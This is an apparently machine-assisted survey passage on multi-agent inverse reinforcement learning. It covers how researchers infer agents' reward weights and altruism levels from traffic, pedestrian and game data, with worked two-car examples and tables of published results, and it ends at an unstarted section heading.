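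Matching component totals, as the single-agent methods do, also needs an extra assumption here. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that matching every player's totals still guarantees each player the same expected cost as in the demonstrations. But the maximum-entropy distribution with those totals makes a joint trajectory's probability grow exponentially with the sum of all the players' rewards, which is how a team would behave. A team minimizing the two drivers' summed costs would respond only to w1 + w2, and no value of that sum produces the observed moves, because driver 1's push requires a sum of 0.8 and driver 2's requires 1.25. Inga and colleagues therefore develop separate methods for teams and for players with their own aims. They also distinguish players who commit to a whole sequence of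 moves at the start from players who keep reacting to the current state.

### Solving the game for every guess

One approach still solves the game repeatedly but reduces the computation each solution takes. In *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021) do this with a version of the quantal response equilibrium for agents who make continuous choices over time. They prove that this noisy equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of a modified game in which each agent is also rewarded for the entropy of its own policy. With a single agent, the noisy equilibrium reduces to the maximum-entropy model.

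With this kind of noise, each driver's choice in the two-car example follows a bell curve centred on the best reply to the partner's average push. The average pushes therefore satisfy the same equations as before, and averages of 0.8 and 0.5 still give the same weights. But the curves are wide, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so even after 100 encounters the estimate of w1 would be 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.3.

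The same property also holds in longer games if the next state is a linear function of the current state and everyone's moves, the costs are quadratic and the random disturbances are Gaussian. Each agent's long-run cost is then a quadratic function of the state. An algorithm can start at the last time step and work backwards, finding all the agents' policies at each step from one set of linear equations. These are the coupled Riccati equations, called "coupled" because each agent's long-run cost depends on everyone's policies.

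Driving is not a linear-quadratic game, so Mehr and colleagues approximate it. They start from a guessed trajectory, build a linear-quadratic game that resembles the original near that trajectory, solve it, move the trajectory a little way towards the solution, and repeat. To fit the weights, they sample trajectories from the resulting equilibrium and compare one agent's average component totals with those in the demonstrations. They adjust that agent's weights, solve the game again, and move on to the next agent.

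The other agents' policies don't stay fixed as the weights are adjusted, so each adjustment is no longer just a gradient step that compares observed totals with expected totals. Concavity also no longer rules out false peaks, as it did for a single demonstrator. The approximation finds only an equilibrium near its starting trajectory. If a merge has one equilibrium where the first car goes and another where it waits, the starting guess may determine which one the weights are fitted to.

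Mehr and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents who headed for their goals while avoiding each other. The three components were keeping to a reference path, closeness to others and control effort. A rival method fitted each agent separately and treated the others as obstacles. For each component, the researchers measured the distance between its distribution under the learned costs and its distribution in the demonstrations, with 0 meaning identical. In one two-agent task, the distance for closeness to others was 0.044 for the multi-agent method and 1.766 for the rival. In a three-agent task, the rival did better on control effort, which has the least to do with other agents. The simulated agents followed exactly the noisy equilibrium that the method assumes, so these results mainly show that the fitting works when the assumption is right.

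The more telling test used 87 recorded merges at a highway on-ramp in China, from a traffic collection called INTERACTION. The merging car and the car behind it each had nine weights, covering efficiency, comfort and safety, while the car ahead counted as an obstacle. Over five seconds, the multi-agent method predicted positions clearly better than the single-agent one. It did about as well as the intelligent driver model, a hand-built formula for following another car, whose parameters the researchers had fitted to the same data. The averages are more mixed:

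| | Recorded | Multi-agent | Single-agent | Hand-built formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Speed of following car (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Merging car to car ahead (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
| Merging car to following car (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 7.01 | 6.84 |

The multi-agent method came closest on both speeds but did worst on the distance between the two cars that were negotiating. It made that distance 1.27 metres too large, while the other two methods were off by 0.44 and 0.60 metres. Mehr and colleagues suggest that distances are more uncertain than speeds. That may be true, but this distance is where one would most expect a model of interaction to help.

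Using a short list of components reduces the amount of data needed. The 87 merges are a reasonable amount for fitting 18 weights by comparing averages, but would be very little for learning two unrestricted reward functions. However, someone has to choose the nine components by hand, and Mehr and colleagues list removing that step as future work.

### One problem per agent

The arithmetic of the two-car example suggests that we can reduce computation by taking the other agents' behaviour as given and solving an ordinary inverse problem for each agent. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to reduce a problem with N agents to N single-agent problems while still satisfying formal conditions for rational play. But they also found that rewards learned naively in this way led to undesirable behaviour when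 agents pursued them in games with different players.

This could happen with the two cars. Driver 1's push of 0.8 also fits the cost (u1 − 0.8)², which describes someone who likes to push at 0.8 and doesn't mind conflict. Both explanations predict the same push with the original partner, but with the partner who pushes at 1, this cost predicts 0.8 and the weighted form predicts 0.6. The weighted form avoided this problem only because the example fixed the preferred push at 1. An analyst who had to estimate that number too would need to see driver 1 with a second partner. Fu and colleagues looked for conditions that identify rewards exactly in simple matrix games, Markov games and auctions, and report that the rewards they learned there carry over to new settings.

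*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) also sets up a separate problem for each agent, but refines its estimate of the other agents' behavior during learning. Its method, MAMQL, estimates the long-run value of each of an agent's actions, averaged over the other agents' current learned policies, and updates these averages as the policies change. This treats the other agents as part of a random environment, so an existing single-agent method applies.

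Even the averaging can take a lot of computation. At a junction with four cars and three possible actions each, every car faces 27 combinations of the others' actions at each moment, and each combination can lead to a different next state. Haynam and colleagues avoid most of this computation by using only the next state recorded in the data. This introduces a bias, which should shrink as the learned policies get closer to the demonstrators'.

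MAMQL was tested in three simulated settings. In Gems, two agents on a grid earn 1 for a gem of their own colour and 6 for a purple gem, which they can collect only if both are standing on one at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks earn points for delivering soup. In the third setting, four cars cross a junction, earning 2 for arriving and losing 4 for crashing. The table gives average returns, per agent for Gems and for the whole group in the other two.

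| | Gems | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Multi-agent version without averaging | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Each agent learned separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |

MAMQL nearly matched the demonstrators at the junction but earned only a little over half their reward in Overcooked. It needed 3.5 to 8 times fewer training episodes than the version without averaging. In Gems, agents trained with that version usually went only for the purple gems, while MAMQL's agents also picked up gems of their own colour along the way, so they had learned something about the balance between shared and individual reward.

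However, averaging loses some information. Suppose a partner steps onto a purple gem half the time. A reward of 6 that requires both agents to be there has the same average as a reward of 3 that doesn't depend on the partner. But the two rewards would predict quite different behaviour with a partner who never goes near the purple gems. MAMQL recovers the average, then fits one of the many full rewards consistent with it.

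A short list of components could narrow this down. MAMQL's rewards are neural networks, so they have no named weights. If the reward were a weighted sum, the last step would be an ordinary regression of the average rewards on the average components, with only a few unknowns. Haynam and colleagues didn't try this. Their demonstrators were all trained programs, not people, and they acknowledge that people may have biases that a Boltzmann choice model doesn't capture.

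### Walking through a crowd

Unlike for cars, there is no good equation for how pedestrians move. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method of Mehr and colleagues by assuming that people walk at constant velocity. Each person has their own weights on three reward components: distance to the goal, distance to other people and control effort. This allows one person to be in a hurry while another keeps well clear of everybody.

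The constant-velocity assumption can make the formula for the spread of each person's choices fail. That spread depends on how sharply the cost curves around the person's path. If everyone walks in nearly straight lines, the estimated curvature is close to zero and the formula may not give a valid spread. Chandra and colleagues fix this by adding randomness to everyone's choices until the calculation works. They chose the amount by trial and judgement, and they have no bound on how much it changes the predicted behaviour. If the model's walkers are noisier than real ones, the weights have to change to compensate.

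The tests used five older collections of pedestrian data and Speedway, a new one from a busy crossing at the University of Texas at Austin. On Speedway, the average error in predicted position was 0.26 metres, against 0.40 for single-agent maximum-entropy inference, and the error at the end of the path was 0.60 metres, against 0.80. Both improvements are smaller than the more than twofold gain claimed in the abstract for this data set. Across the five older, sparser collections, the average error did fall by more than half, from 0.52 to 0.22 metres.

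The method models interaction, so it is odd that it helps least in the densest crowd. This may be partly because of how the researchers built Speedway. They kept 20 individual paths, five in each of four directions, and combined them into 500 groups of three. Most of those groups probably consist of people who never met, so they can't have been responding to one another. Chandra and colleagues also judge the method only by its predictions, since nobody knows the walkers' true weights. Using only a few components per person makes it possible to fit a crowd, but these results give little reason to trust the weight inferred for how much an individual walker cares about keeping clear of others.

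### What each driver expects of the other

Reading off the weights in the two-car example required an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that each driver correctly anticipated the other's push. Other assumptions give different weights for the same two moves, 0.8 and 0.5:

| What the drivers expect | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each correctly expects the other's move | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Each expects the other to push at 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
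| Driver 1 expects 0.5, driver 2 expects 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Driver 2 commits first, knowing how driver 1 will reply | 0.80 | 1.67 |
| Driver 1 commits first, knowing how driver 2 will reply | none fits | 1.25 |

If driver 1 expected a much pushier partner, a weight of 0.4 is enough to explain the same caution. In the last row, no weight explains it, however large. Given driver 2's replies, conflict peaks when driver 1 pushes at 0.8. Pushing slightly harder would bring driver 1 closer to the preferred push without increasing conflict, so a driver who knew those replies would never choose 0.8.

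Equilibrium is a strong assumption about people because it requires everyone's expectations to be right. The noisy version relaxes this only partly, since agents make mistakes in choosing but still know how likely the others are to take each action. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) instead assumes that people reason to a limited depth. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and seeks immediate reward. A level-1 driver assumes the others are at level 0 and makes Boltzmann choices accordingly, a level-2 driver assumes they are at level 1, and so on.

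Assigning each driver a level of reasoning removes the circular dependence between their plans. An algorithm can calculate level 0 first, then level 1 as a response to level 0, then level 2 as a response to level 1, without searching for an equilibrium. However, it has to infer each driver's level as well as the weights. Tian and colleagues start with all levels equally likely and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observed action. They then adjust the weights to make the demonstrations more probable, averaging over the levels, and repeat both steps.

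The experiment used 30 merges from the INTERACTION data for fitting and 15 for testing, with reward weights on progress, comfort and safety. One comparison method put every driver at level 1. Another assigned the roles of leader and follower in advance and gave each driver the other's actual future path. The method with inferred levels reproduced the drivers' decisions to yield or not 93% of the time, against 73% and 60% for the others. With only 15 test merges, the difference between 93% and 73% is about three merges.

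The three methods also produced different estimates of what the drivers wanted. With inferred levels, the merging driver balanced all three components, and the driver already in the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to the others. When every driver was assumed to be at level 1, both drivers seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. With fixed roles, repeated fits for the driver in the lane fell into two clusters, one emphasizing safety and the other progress. The same recordings can therefore suggest that this driver prioritizes safety or neglects it, depending on how deeply the analyst assumes people think. Results on the test merges support using inferred levels, but no one has independent evidence of these drivers' weights.

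Tian and colleagues' model keeps each driver's level constant during an encounter, which they suspect is wrong. In the traffic data, drivers sometimes seemed to compete briefly for the upper hand at the start of a merge. Expectations can also change as people learn about each other. Suppose driver 1, with w1 = 0.8, at first expects the partner to push at 1 and then realizes that the partner pushes at only 0.5. Driver 1's push rises from 0.6 to 0.8. An analyst who assumed that driver 1 had known the partner's actual push all along would infer a weight of 1.6 at first and 0.8 later, and might conclude that the driver had become half as cautious.

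### Inverse linear-quadratic games

In the two-car example, we could find the weights from the recorded moves without solving the game. Two recent papers extend this shortcut to linear-quadratic games that unfold over time. *Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (Günther, Thömmes and colleagues, 2025) considers players who each react to the current state by a linear rule that can change over time. The method first uses least squares to estimate these rules from several recorded runs. Substituting the estimated rules into the coupled Riccati equations removes the coupling, just as substituting the partner's observed push did for the two cars. Each player's weights then appear in a separate set of linear equations.

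The components are squares and products of the state variables and controls. Some, such as squared control effort, have natural names, but products of two different variables are harder to name. The noise also differs from that in the noisy equilibrium, because random disturbances change the state but the players always choose the equilibrium move.

Günther and colleagues prove that the equations determine each player's weights up to a common scale if they contain enough independent information. This requires each player's controls to act directly on every state variable, as they do in the paper's simulated two-player example. In a merge, however, one driver's accelerator has no direct effect on the other car's speed. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the traffic problems that motivate much of this research, although the equations may still yield weights that reproduce the behaviour.

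In the simulation, with 20 runs of 500 time steps each, the recovered costs reproduced the players' average moves to within 0.005% and the variances to within 2%. The computation took about 17 seconds. Using only 20 of the time steps cut the computation time to 1.4 seconds, but the error in the average moves rose to 6% and the errors in the variances rose to between 11% and 14%. These figures measure how well the costs reproduce behaviour, so they don't show how close the recovered weights are to the true ones.

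*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) adds limits that all agents share, such as a minimum distance between cars. A driver near such a limit could turn sharply to pursue their own aim or to stay within the limit. The algorithm first finds the combined effect of the two, then uses the known limit to work out its share and attributes the rest to the driver's own cost. In 100 randomly generated games with three players and 20 time steps, the recovered costs closely reproduced the original policies and paths. However, both steps can have more than one solution. The algorithm picks one, and Ren and Kamgarpour leave to future work the question of when the solution is unique.

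They also ask how well recovered costs work in a slightly different system, this time without shared limits. They prove that if the costs and the equations of motion are each off by at most a small amount ε, the agents' costs change by at most a constant times ε. But that constant grows exponentially with the square of the number of time steps, which makes the bound too large to offer practical reassurance. With three agents and 20 steps, even 3 to the power 20² has 191 digits.

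Actual performance was much better than the bound. In a simulated junction with three cars, the median loss grew in proportion to ε for ε up to 0.075, but at 0.1 the cars no longer followed their original paths across the junction. Ren and Kamgarpour then recovered costs for three small wheeled robots on a laboratory floor and used those costs on other surfaces, after measuring how each surface changed the robots' response to their controls.

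| | Laboratory floor | Paper | Fabric | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the equations of motion | 0 | 0.195 | 0.618 | 2.81 |
| Average change in total cost | 0.77 | 2.46 | 6.13 | 42.25 |

The results for the first three surfaces lie almost exactly on a straight line, with about 8.7 units of cost for each unit of error. On the wet floor the wheels slipped and the robots didn't move at all. The robots had the same partners with the same goals on every surface, so these trials don't test the effect of a new partner with different weights, which caused trouble in the two-car example.

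## How can concern for others be one of the components?

In the two-car example, the conflict weight could reflect either fear of a crash or concern for the other driver. To separate the two, researchers make the other agent's reward its own component. Its weight is positive for someone who wants to help, zero for someone who doesn't care either way, and negative for someone who wants to do harm. An observer can measure speed or distance from a recording, but has to infer the other agent's reward from that agent's behaviour, which may itself reflect concern for others.

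### An angle between two rewards

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. *RACE-SM* (2024), a paper on self-driving cars that join traffic, credits Griesinger and colleagues with representing these preferences as angles on a ring. An angle φ combines agent 1's own reward r1 and the partner's reward r2 into a total:

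total reward = cos(φ) r1 + sin(φ) r2

| Angle | Usual name | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | Altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | Prosocial | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0° | Egoistic | 1 | 0 |
| −45° | Competitive | 0.71 | −0.71 |

For angles between −90° and 90°, dividing the total by cos(φ) gives r1 + tan(φ) r2 and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. So tan(φ) is the altruism level, the weight an agent puts on others' rewards relative to its own. The level is 1 at an angle of 45° and 0.5 at about 27°.

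Researchers inferred concern for others before they used this angle. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes a 2009 model by Ullman and colleagues in which a robot can push a piece of cheese that has a goal of its own. The robot earns a "social reward" based on the cheese's reward, and the model infers from the robot's moves whether the robot wants to help or hinder the cheese.

Driving researchers began with the narrower idea of courtesy. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a courtesy component as the extra cost that one driver's path imposes on another, compared with a default. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), researchers fitted two cost functions to recorded highway driving, one with such a component and one without, and the one with courtesy reproduced the human driving more accurately.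 But the definition above sets the component to zero whenever there is no extra cost, so a driver gets no credit for leaving someone better off than the default would.

### Predicting highway merges

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) applied the angle to predicting what drivers will do. They first learned drivers' ordinary rewards from recorded traffic with the maximum-entropy method, using components such as delay, comfort and distance between cars. To estimate a driver's angle, they computed an equilibrium for each of several candidate angles and treated a candidate as more probable the more closely its predicted path matched the one the driver took.

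A self-driving car has to do this while moving, and letting the simulated drivers reply to each other in turn could take too many rounds. Schwarting and colleagues instead wrote down the conditions each driver's plan must satisfy to be a best reply, and solved them for all drivers together.

They tested the method on 92 merges from NGSIM, a public dataset of US highway traffic recordings. The errors below are mean squared errors in position, relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

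| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with angles updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper's headline result, a 25% cut in prediction error, compares the last row with the first. Relative to the game between egoistic drivers, the cut is about 20%, so most of the gain comes from adding the angle. An extra adjustable number for each driver may well improve predictions whatever it represents, so this gain doesn't show that the angle measures concern for others. A stricter test would have compared this model with one that adjusts something else for each driver, such as dislike of risk.

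In the merge that the paper illustrates, the estimated angle for the driver already in the lane starts out egoistic, becomes more prosocial as the driver drops back to open a gap, and returns to egoistic once the other car is in. Here the angle adds little to the observation that the driver yielded. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, a statistically significant difference. This could reflect the merging drivers' attitude to others, or just that their lane was about to end.

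A driver's behaviour can reveal concern for others only when that behaviour affects them, as a simulation showed. The simulated driver had a true angle of 80°, which is close to pure altruism. The estimate was poor while the cars were far apart, quickly approached 80° when the drivers had to negotiate, and drifted away again afterwards.

### What followed

The approach spread quickly. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, lists several planning systems built on it, but notes that they assume a car has access to other drivers' cost functions. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives each driver a social orientation and personal weights on three objectives. In that model, a cooperative driver who doesn't know what another driver wants helps the other with all three objectives.

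*The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) studies how the equilibrium of a two-player game with quadratic costs moves as the players care more about each other. The two-car example is a game of this kind. If driver 1 adds λ1 times driver 2's cost to their own, the best reply becomes

u1 = 1 − (w1 + λ1 w2) u2 / 2

Driver 1 therefore behaves exactly like a selfish driver with a conflict weight of w1 + λ1 w2. If both conflict weights are 1, two selfish drivers each push at 0.667 and incur a cost of 0.556, while two drivers with an altruism level of 0.5 each push at 0.571 and incur a cost of 0.510. Some concern for the other leaves both better off, but an observer who sees only these two drivers can't distinguish concern from a stronger personal dislike of conflict.

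Later work has mostly judged the angle by how well it helps predict traffic. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that few studies have extracted drivers' social preferences from real-world data, and estimates an angle that varies over time to predict who will yield. In *SocialTraj*, Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025) use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate each driver's angle from three seconds of motion. They then predict the next five seconds by giving the estimate to a diffusion model, a neural network that generates likely paths by gradually removing noise. On NGSIM, the best predicted path was on average 0.28 metres from the real one, against 0.35 for the best competing method. On a German highway dataset, it was 0.24 metres, against 0.31. Zhou and colleagues report that estimating the angle contributed to these gains.

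Their angle is hard to read as altruism, though. The "social" part of the reward includes keeping a safe distance from the car in front, which a selfish driver would also want. In the merge they illustrate, a driver who stays slow to let another car in gets an angle of about 135°, which they describe as strongly altruistic. Their formula gives this driver a weight of −0.71 on the driver's own reward, which means the driver wants to be worse off. The merging driver reaches about the same angle while speeding up after the lane change.

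Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, make two objections to using a single angle. It can't distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety, from a selfish one, who cares a lot about their own. It also usually applies to the other driver's whole reward, including goals nobody else can see, such as taking the next exit. They therefore apply the angle only to safety, comfort and normal driving, and add a second number for how much these matter compared with the driver's own goal. Their system generates simulated traffic from chosen values of the two numbers, so it doesn't show whether an observer could infer them from behaviour.

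### Two explanations for one risk weight

Villin and Dimitrakakis tackle the inference problem directly. Each agent i in a group of n has its own reward ri, which doesn't include any concern for others, and an altruism level λi. The reward it acts on is

Ri = ri + λi × (average of the other agents' own rewards)

An agent with a level of −1 cares as much about harming others as about helping itself. If every agent has this level, the rewards sum to zero. If every agent has a level of n − 1, they all share the same total reward and form a team. The model thus covers pure conflict, full cooperation, and much of what lies between.

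The merging driver shows why the two parts are hard to separate. The ten merges gave a progress weight of 6.10 and a risk weight of 7.32. Suppose that a crash is an equal risk to both drivers and that the merging driver's choice doesn't affect the partner's progress. The risk weight is then the driver's own weight plus the altruism level times the partner's weight. If the partner's own risk weight is 4.88, all four drivers in this table would have behaved identically in the recorded merges:

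| Own risk weight | Altruism level | Total with first partner (weight 4.88) | Total with new partner (weight 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.32 | 0 | 7.32 | 7.32 |
| 4.88 | 0.5 | 7.32 | 5.38 |
| 2.44 | 1 | 7.32 | 3.44 |
| 12.20 | −1 | 7.32 | 11.20 |

The driver in the last row would like to endanger the partner but is too afraid of a crash to do it. More merges with the same partner can't rule this driver out, but merges with a new partner who hardly minds risk can, because the four drivers then behave differently. The selfish driver still chooses to go now 20% of the time, while the driver with an altruism level of 0.5 does so 36% of the time.

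If the observer knows both partners' own weights, it can find the altruism level by dividing the change in the total by the change in the partner's weight. If the total falls from 7.32 to 5.38 when the partner's weight changes by 3.88, the altruism level is 1.94 / 3.88 = 0.5. In practice, the observer can only estimate the totals. Even if these two drivers were the only candidates, the observer would need about 40 merges with the new partner, on average, to favour the right one by 20 to 1. A new partner with a weight of 4.88 would provide no information.

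### When a second group is enough

Usually the observer doesn't know the partners' own rewards either, so Villin and Dimitrakakis ask when behaviour alone can reveal everyone's rewards and altruism levels. They assume that each group is at a quantal response (noisy) equilibrium. If agent i chooses action a in state s with probability πi, then

log πi(s, a) / β = ri(s, a) + λi r̄(s) + γ × (expected value of the next state) − (value of this state)

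Here β is the consistency of the choices, γ is the discount factor and r̄(s) is the average of the other agents' own expected rewards in state s, given how they behave. All the values are agent i's.

Every agent must appear in at least two groups. An observer who saw agent i in only one group could raise λi by 0.1 and lower the agent's own reward in every state by 0.1 × r̄(s) without changing the predicted choices. In a second group, the companions have different expected rewards, so the same correction generally fails. The observer could also try to compensate by rescaling the companions' own rewards, but this would contradict how those companions behave in their other groups.

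Their theorem covers n + 1 agents, each observed at equilibrium in two groups. It states that an observer can identify the altruism levels exactly, and each agent's own reward up to an added constant, if and only if every agent's two groups satisfy a rank condition. (The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others.) With only one group, the agents' own rewards would keep the usual ambiguity even if the observer already knew the altruism levels, so the second group resolves both problems.

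To check the condition for agent i, let T(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when agent i takes action a and the companions in the first group behave as observed, and let T′(a) be the same matrix for the second group. For each action, put I − γT(a) and I − γT′(a) side by side, where I is the identity matrix, then stack the results for all actions. With S states, the stacked matrix has 2S columns, one for the value of each state in each group. The condition requires this matrix to have rank 2S − 1.

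This is the highest rank possible, because the observer can always add a constant to every value in one group and subtract it from every value in the other without changing any prediction. The condition means that any other adjustment of the values changes at least one prediction. If the companions behave identically in both groups, the right half of the stack repeats the left half, and the rank can't exceed S. With 512 states, the rank would be at most 512 instead of the required 1,023.

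The condition concerns how the companions behave, whereas in the merging example it mattered what they wanted. The two usually go together, but not always. Suppose an agent has two possible partners who want nothing for themselves, one who likes to help the agent and one who likes to hinder it. Their behaviour can differ enough to satisfy the condition, but they have no rewards of their own for the agent to care about, so any altruism level explains the agent's choices equally well. The theorem therefore also requires that the companions have rewards of their own, which its statement leaves out.

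The observer needs only one extra agent and three groups for every agent to appear twice. In a two-player game, for example, three drivers could meet in each of the three possible pairs. Checking the rank condition is harder, because the observer has only a limited record of imperfect behaviour and often can't choose who meets whom. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore recommend using whatever groups are available and estimating a probability distribution over the rewards and altruism levels.

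### Two Bayesian methods

Their direct method proposes own rewards and altruism levels for all the agents, computes each group's equilibrium, and calculates how probable the recorded actions are at that equilibrium. Each agent keeps the same own reward and altruism level in every group, so observing it in one group helps explain its actions in another. The method averages over possible values of β, so the observer needn't know how consistent the agents are. Solving the games repeatedly is slow, and the method depends on the agents being at equilibrium.

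The policy-first method avoids both problems. It first estimates how each group behaves from the recorded actions alone and samples plausible policies. It then proposes rewards and altruism levels and measures how far each sampled policy is from optimal under them. The probability of a proposal falls exponentially with this gap.

They tried two versions of the gap. The best-response gap is the most that any agent could gain by switching to its best policy while the others kept theirs. The Boltzmann gap is the largest difference, across agents, between an agent's observed choice probabilities and the Boltzmann choices it would make if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. The Boltzmann gap needs no planning, because it only evaluates the policies already estimated. This is the same shortcut as using the partner's recorded push in the two-car example.

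Both methods sample possible rewards by moving towards more probable ones and adding random noise at each step. In the random games described below, the direct method took about 6,200 seconds and the policy-first method with the Boltzmann gap took 384.

### Random games and a kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis first generated random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. There were four agents, and so four possible groups of three. The agents' altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. Every method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided equally among the four. The table gives the error in the inferred altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing has an error of 1.

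| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, Boltzmann gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Policy-first, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |

Splitting the same amount of data among four groups cut the best method's error by a factor of almost 15. MAMQL, which averages over the other agents' learned policies, did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers adapted it to this reward model but not to several groups, so its 0.855 is best compared with the 0.352 in the same column.

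The direct method's 0.059 with one group is surprising, since behaviour in one group shouldn't be enough to determine the altruism level. The extra information probably came from the method's prior on own rewards, which was tighter than the policy-first method's. A tight prior limits how far own rewards can shift to compensate for a wrong altruism level. In further tests, both methods did badly when this prior was too tight or too loose. With a nearly flat prior, their estimates of own rewards were no better than guesses. The low errors therefore depend on a well-chosen prior as well as on varied groups. The direct method was also less reliable in four-player games, where its estimates got worse with more data.

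The second experiment tested whether the separation is useful in practice. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen based on the game Overcooked. One earned rewards for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so they were slightly hostile and might, for example, block the pot. After inferring the chefs' own rewards from 1,000 trajectories, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI agent. The agent's reward was that chef's inferred own reward plus the partner's inferred own reward multiplied by a chosen altruism level from −8 to 8.

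The question was how much the partner would benefit compared with having an AI agent that knew the true rewards. Errors for the inferred rewards are again relative to random guessing.

| Basis for the AI agent | Error in own rewards | Error in partner's value |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first method, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-first method, one pair | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.330 | 0.450 |
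| Copying the recorded chef | none inferred | 0.548 |

The AI agent helped or hindered its partner almost exactly as intended when it used rewards inferred from three pairs, even though none of the recorded chefs had been helpful. Raising the altruism level of agents built with MAMQL, however, didn't improve the partner's results and sometimes made them worse.

The failure came from misjudging what the partner wanted. The researchers set the AI agent's altruism level themselves, so an error in the inferred levels could do no direct harm. But a method that mixes up the two parts can include some of a chef's hostility in that chef's inferred own reward. If a chef blocked the pot out of spite, the method might infer that the chef likes standing there. An AI agent that cares about this chef would then make room at the pot instead of helping with the soup, and a higher altruism level would strengthen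 this tendency.

### What the agents know about one another

These experiments are a good check of the theory, but they used simulated agents at the kind of noisy equilibrium the theory assumes. The environments were also small; the kitchen had 3,420 states, the most that would fit in the graphics card's memory. The methods also had to be given a model of how each action changes the state. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave larger environments with unknown dynamics to future work.

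They also assume that agents know one another's own rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who know each other well, and point out that otherwise behaviour would change as people learned more. The assumption is doubtful for strangers in traffic, and agents can cooperate without this knowledge. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents that never saw one another's rewards. Each agent learned a model of its own reward, then used it to judge how well the others were doing, much as a person might imagine being in someone else's place.

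The tests used three games where selfish agents do badly. In one, agents must pull a lever, at a loss to themselves, so that others can escape. In another, they must clean a river so that apples grow, and in the third they must leave enough apples for the supply to recover. The best of the agents with concern for others outperformed agents without it in all three games, and matched agents that saw the true rewards in the first two. In a variant of the river game, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others. The group still cooperated, even though the agents misjudged one another.

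If the merging driver assumes that everyone feels the same about risk, an observer can't detect the driver's altruism by changing partners. A driver with a risk weight of 4.88 and an altruism level of 0.5 would have a total weight of 4.88 + 0.5 × 4.88 = 7.32 with every partner. An observer who assumes that the driver knows each partner's true weight would wrongly conclude from this constant total that the driver is purely selfish.

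Changing the partner's situation, instead of the partner's tastes, would distinguish a driver who projects their own feelings onto others from a selfish one. Suppose the new partner is a motorcyclist who would suffer twice as much in a crash. The projecting driver now acts with a total weight of 4.88 + 0.5 × 2 × 4.88 = 9.76, while the selfish driver stays at 7.32. To see this, the observer has to measure the risk to each person separately, much as the earlier courtesy component kept the burden on the other driver separate.

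The model also assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. Suppose the merging driver's own weight is 4.88, and their altruism level is 0.5 towards the first partner, a friend, and 0 towards the second, a stranger with a weight of 1.0. The totals are 7.32 and 4.88. An observer who assumes a single altruism level would wrongly infer a level of 0.63 and an own weight of 4.25, because these values fit both totals perfectly.

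Some people also care more about whether the shares are fair than about how much others get. Mohamed and colleagues included inequity-averse agents, which lose reward whenever they are ahead of or behind the others. In the river game, the most productive group of agents valued the average of the others' true rewards, the same component as in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model. That group harvested 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got nothing. A group of inequity-averse agents that judged others by their own reward models harvested about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

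An inequity-averse agent has no single altruism level, because it would appear kind to a poorer partner and spiteful to a richer one. Suppose it loses 0.25 for each unit by which it is ahead of its partner and 0.5 for each unit by which it is behind. When it is ahead, its total reward is 0.75 times its own plus 0.25 times the partner's, which is an altruism level of 1/3. When it is behind, its total reward is 1.5 times its own minus 0.5 times the partner's, which is a level of −1/3.

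## Can the weights depend on the situation or change over time?

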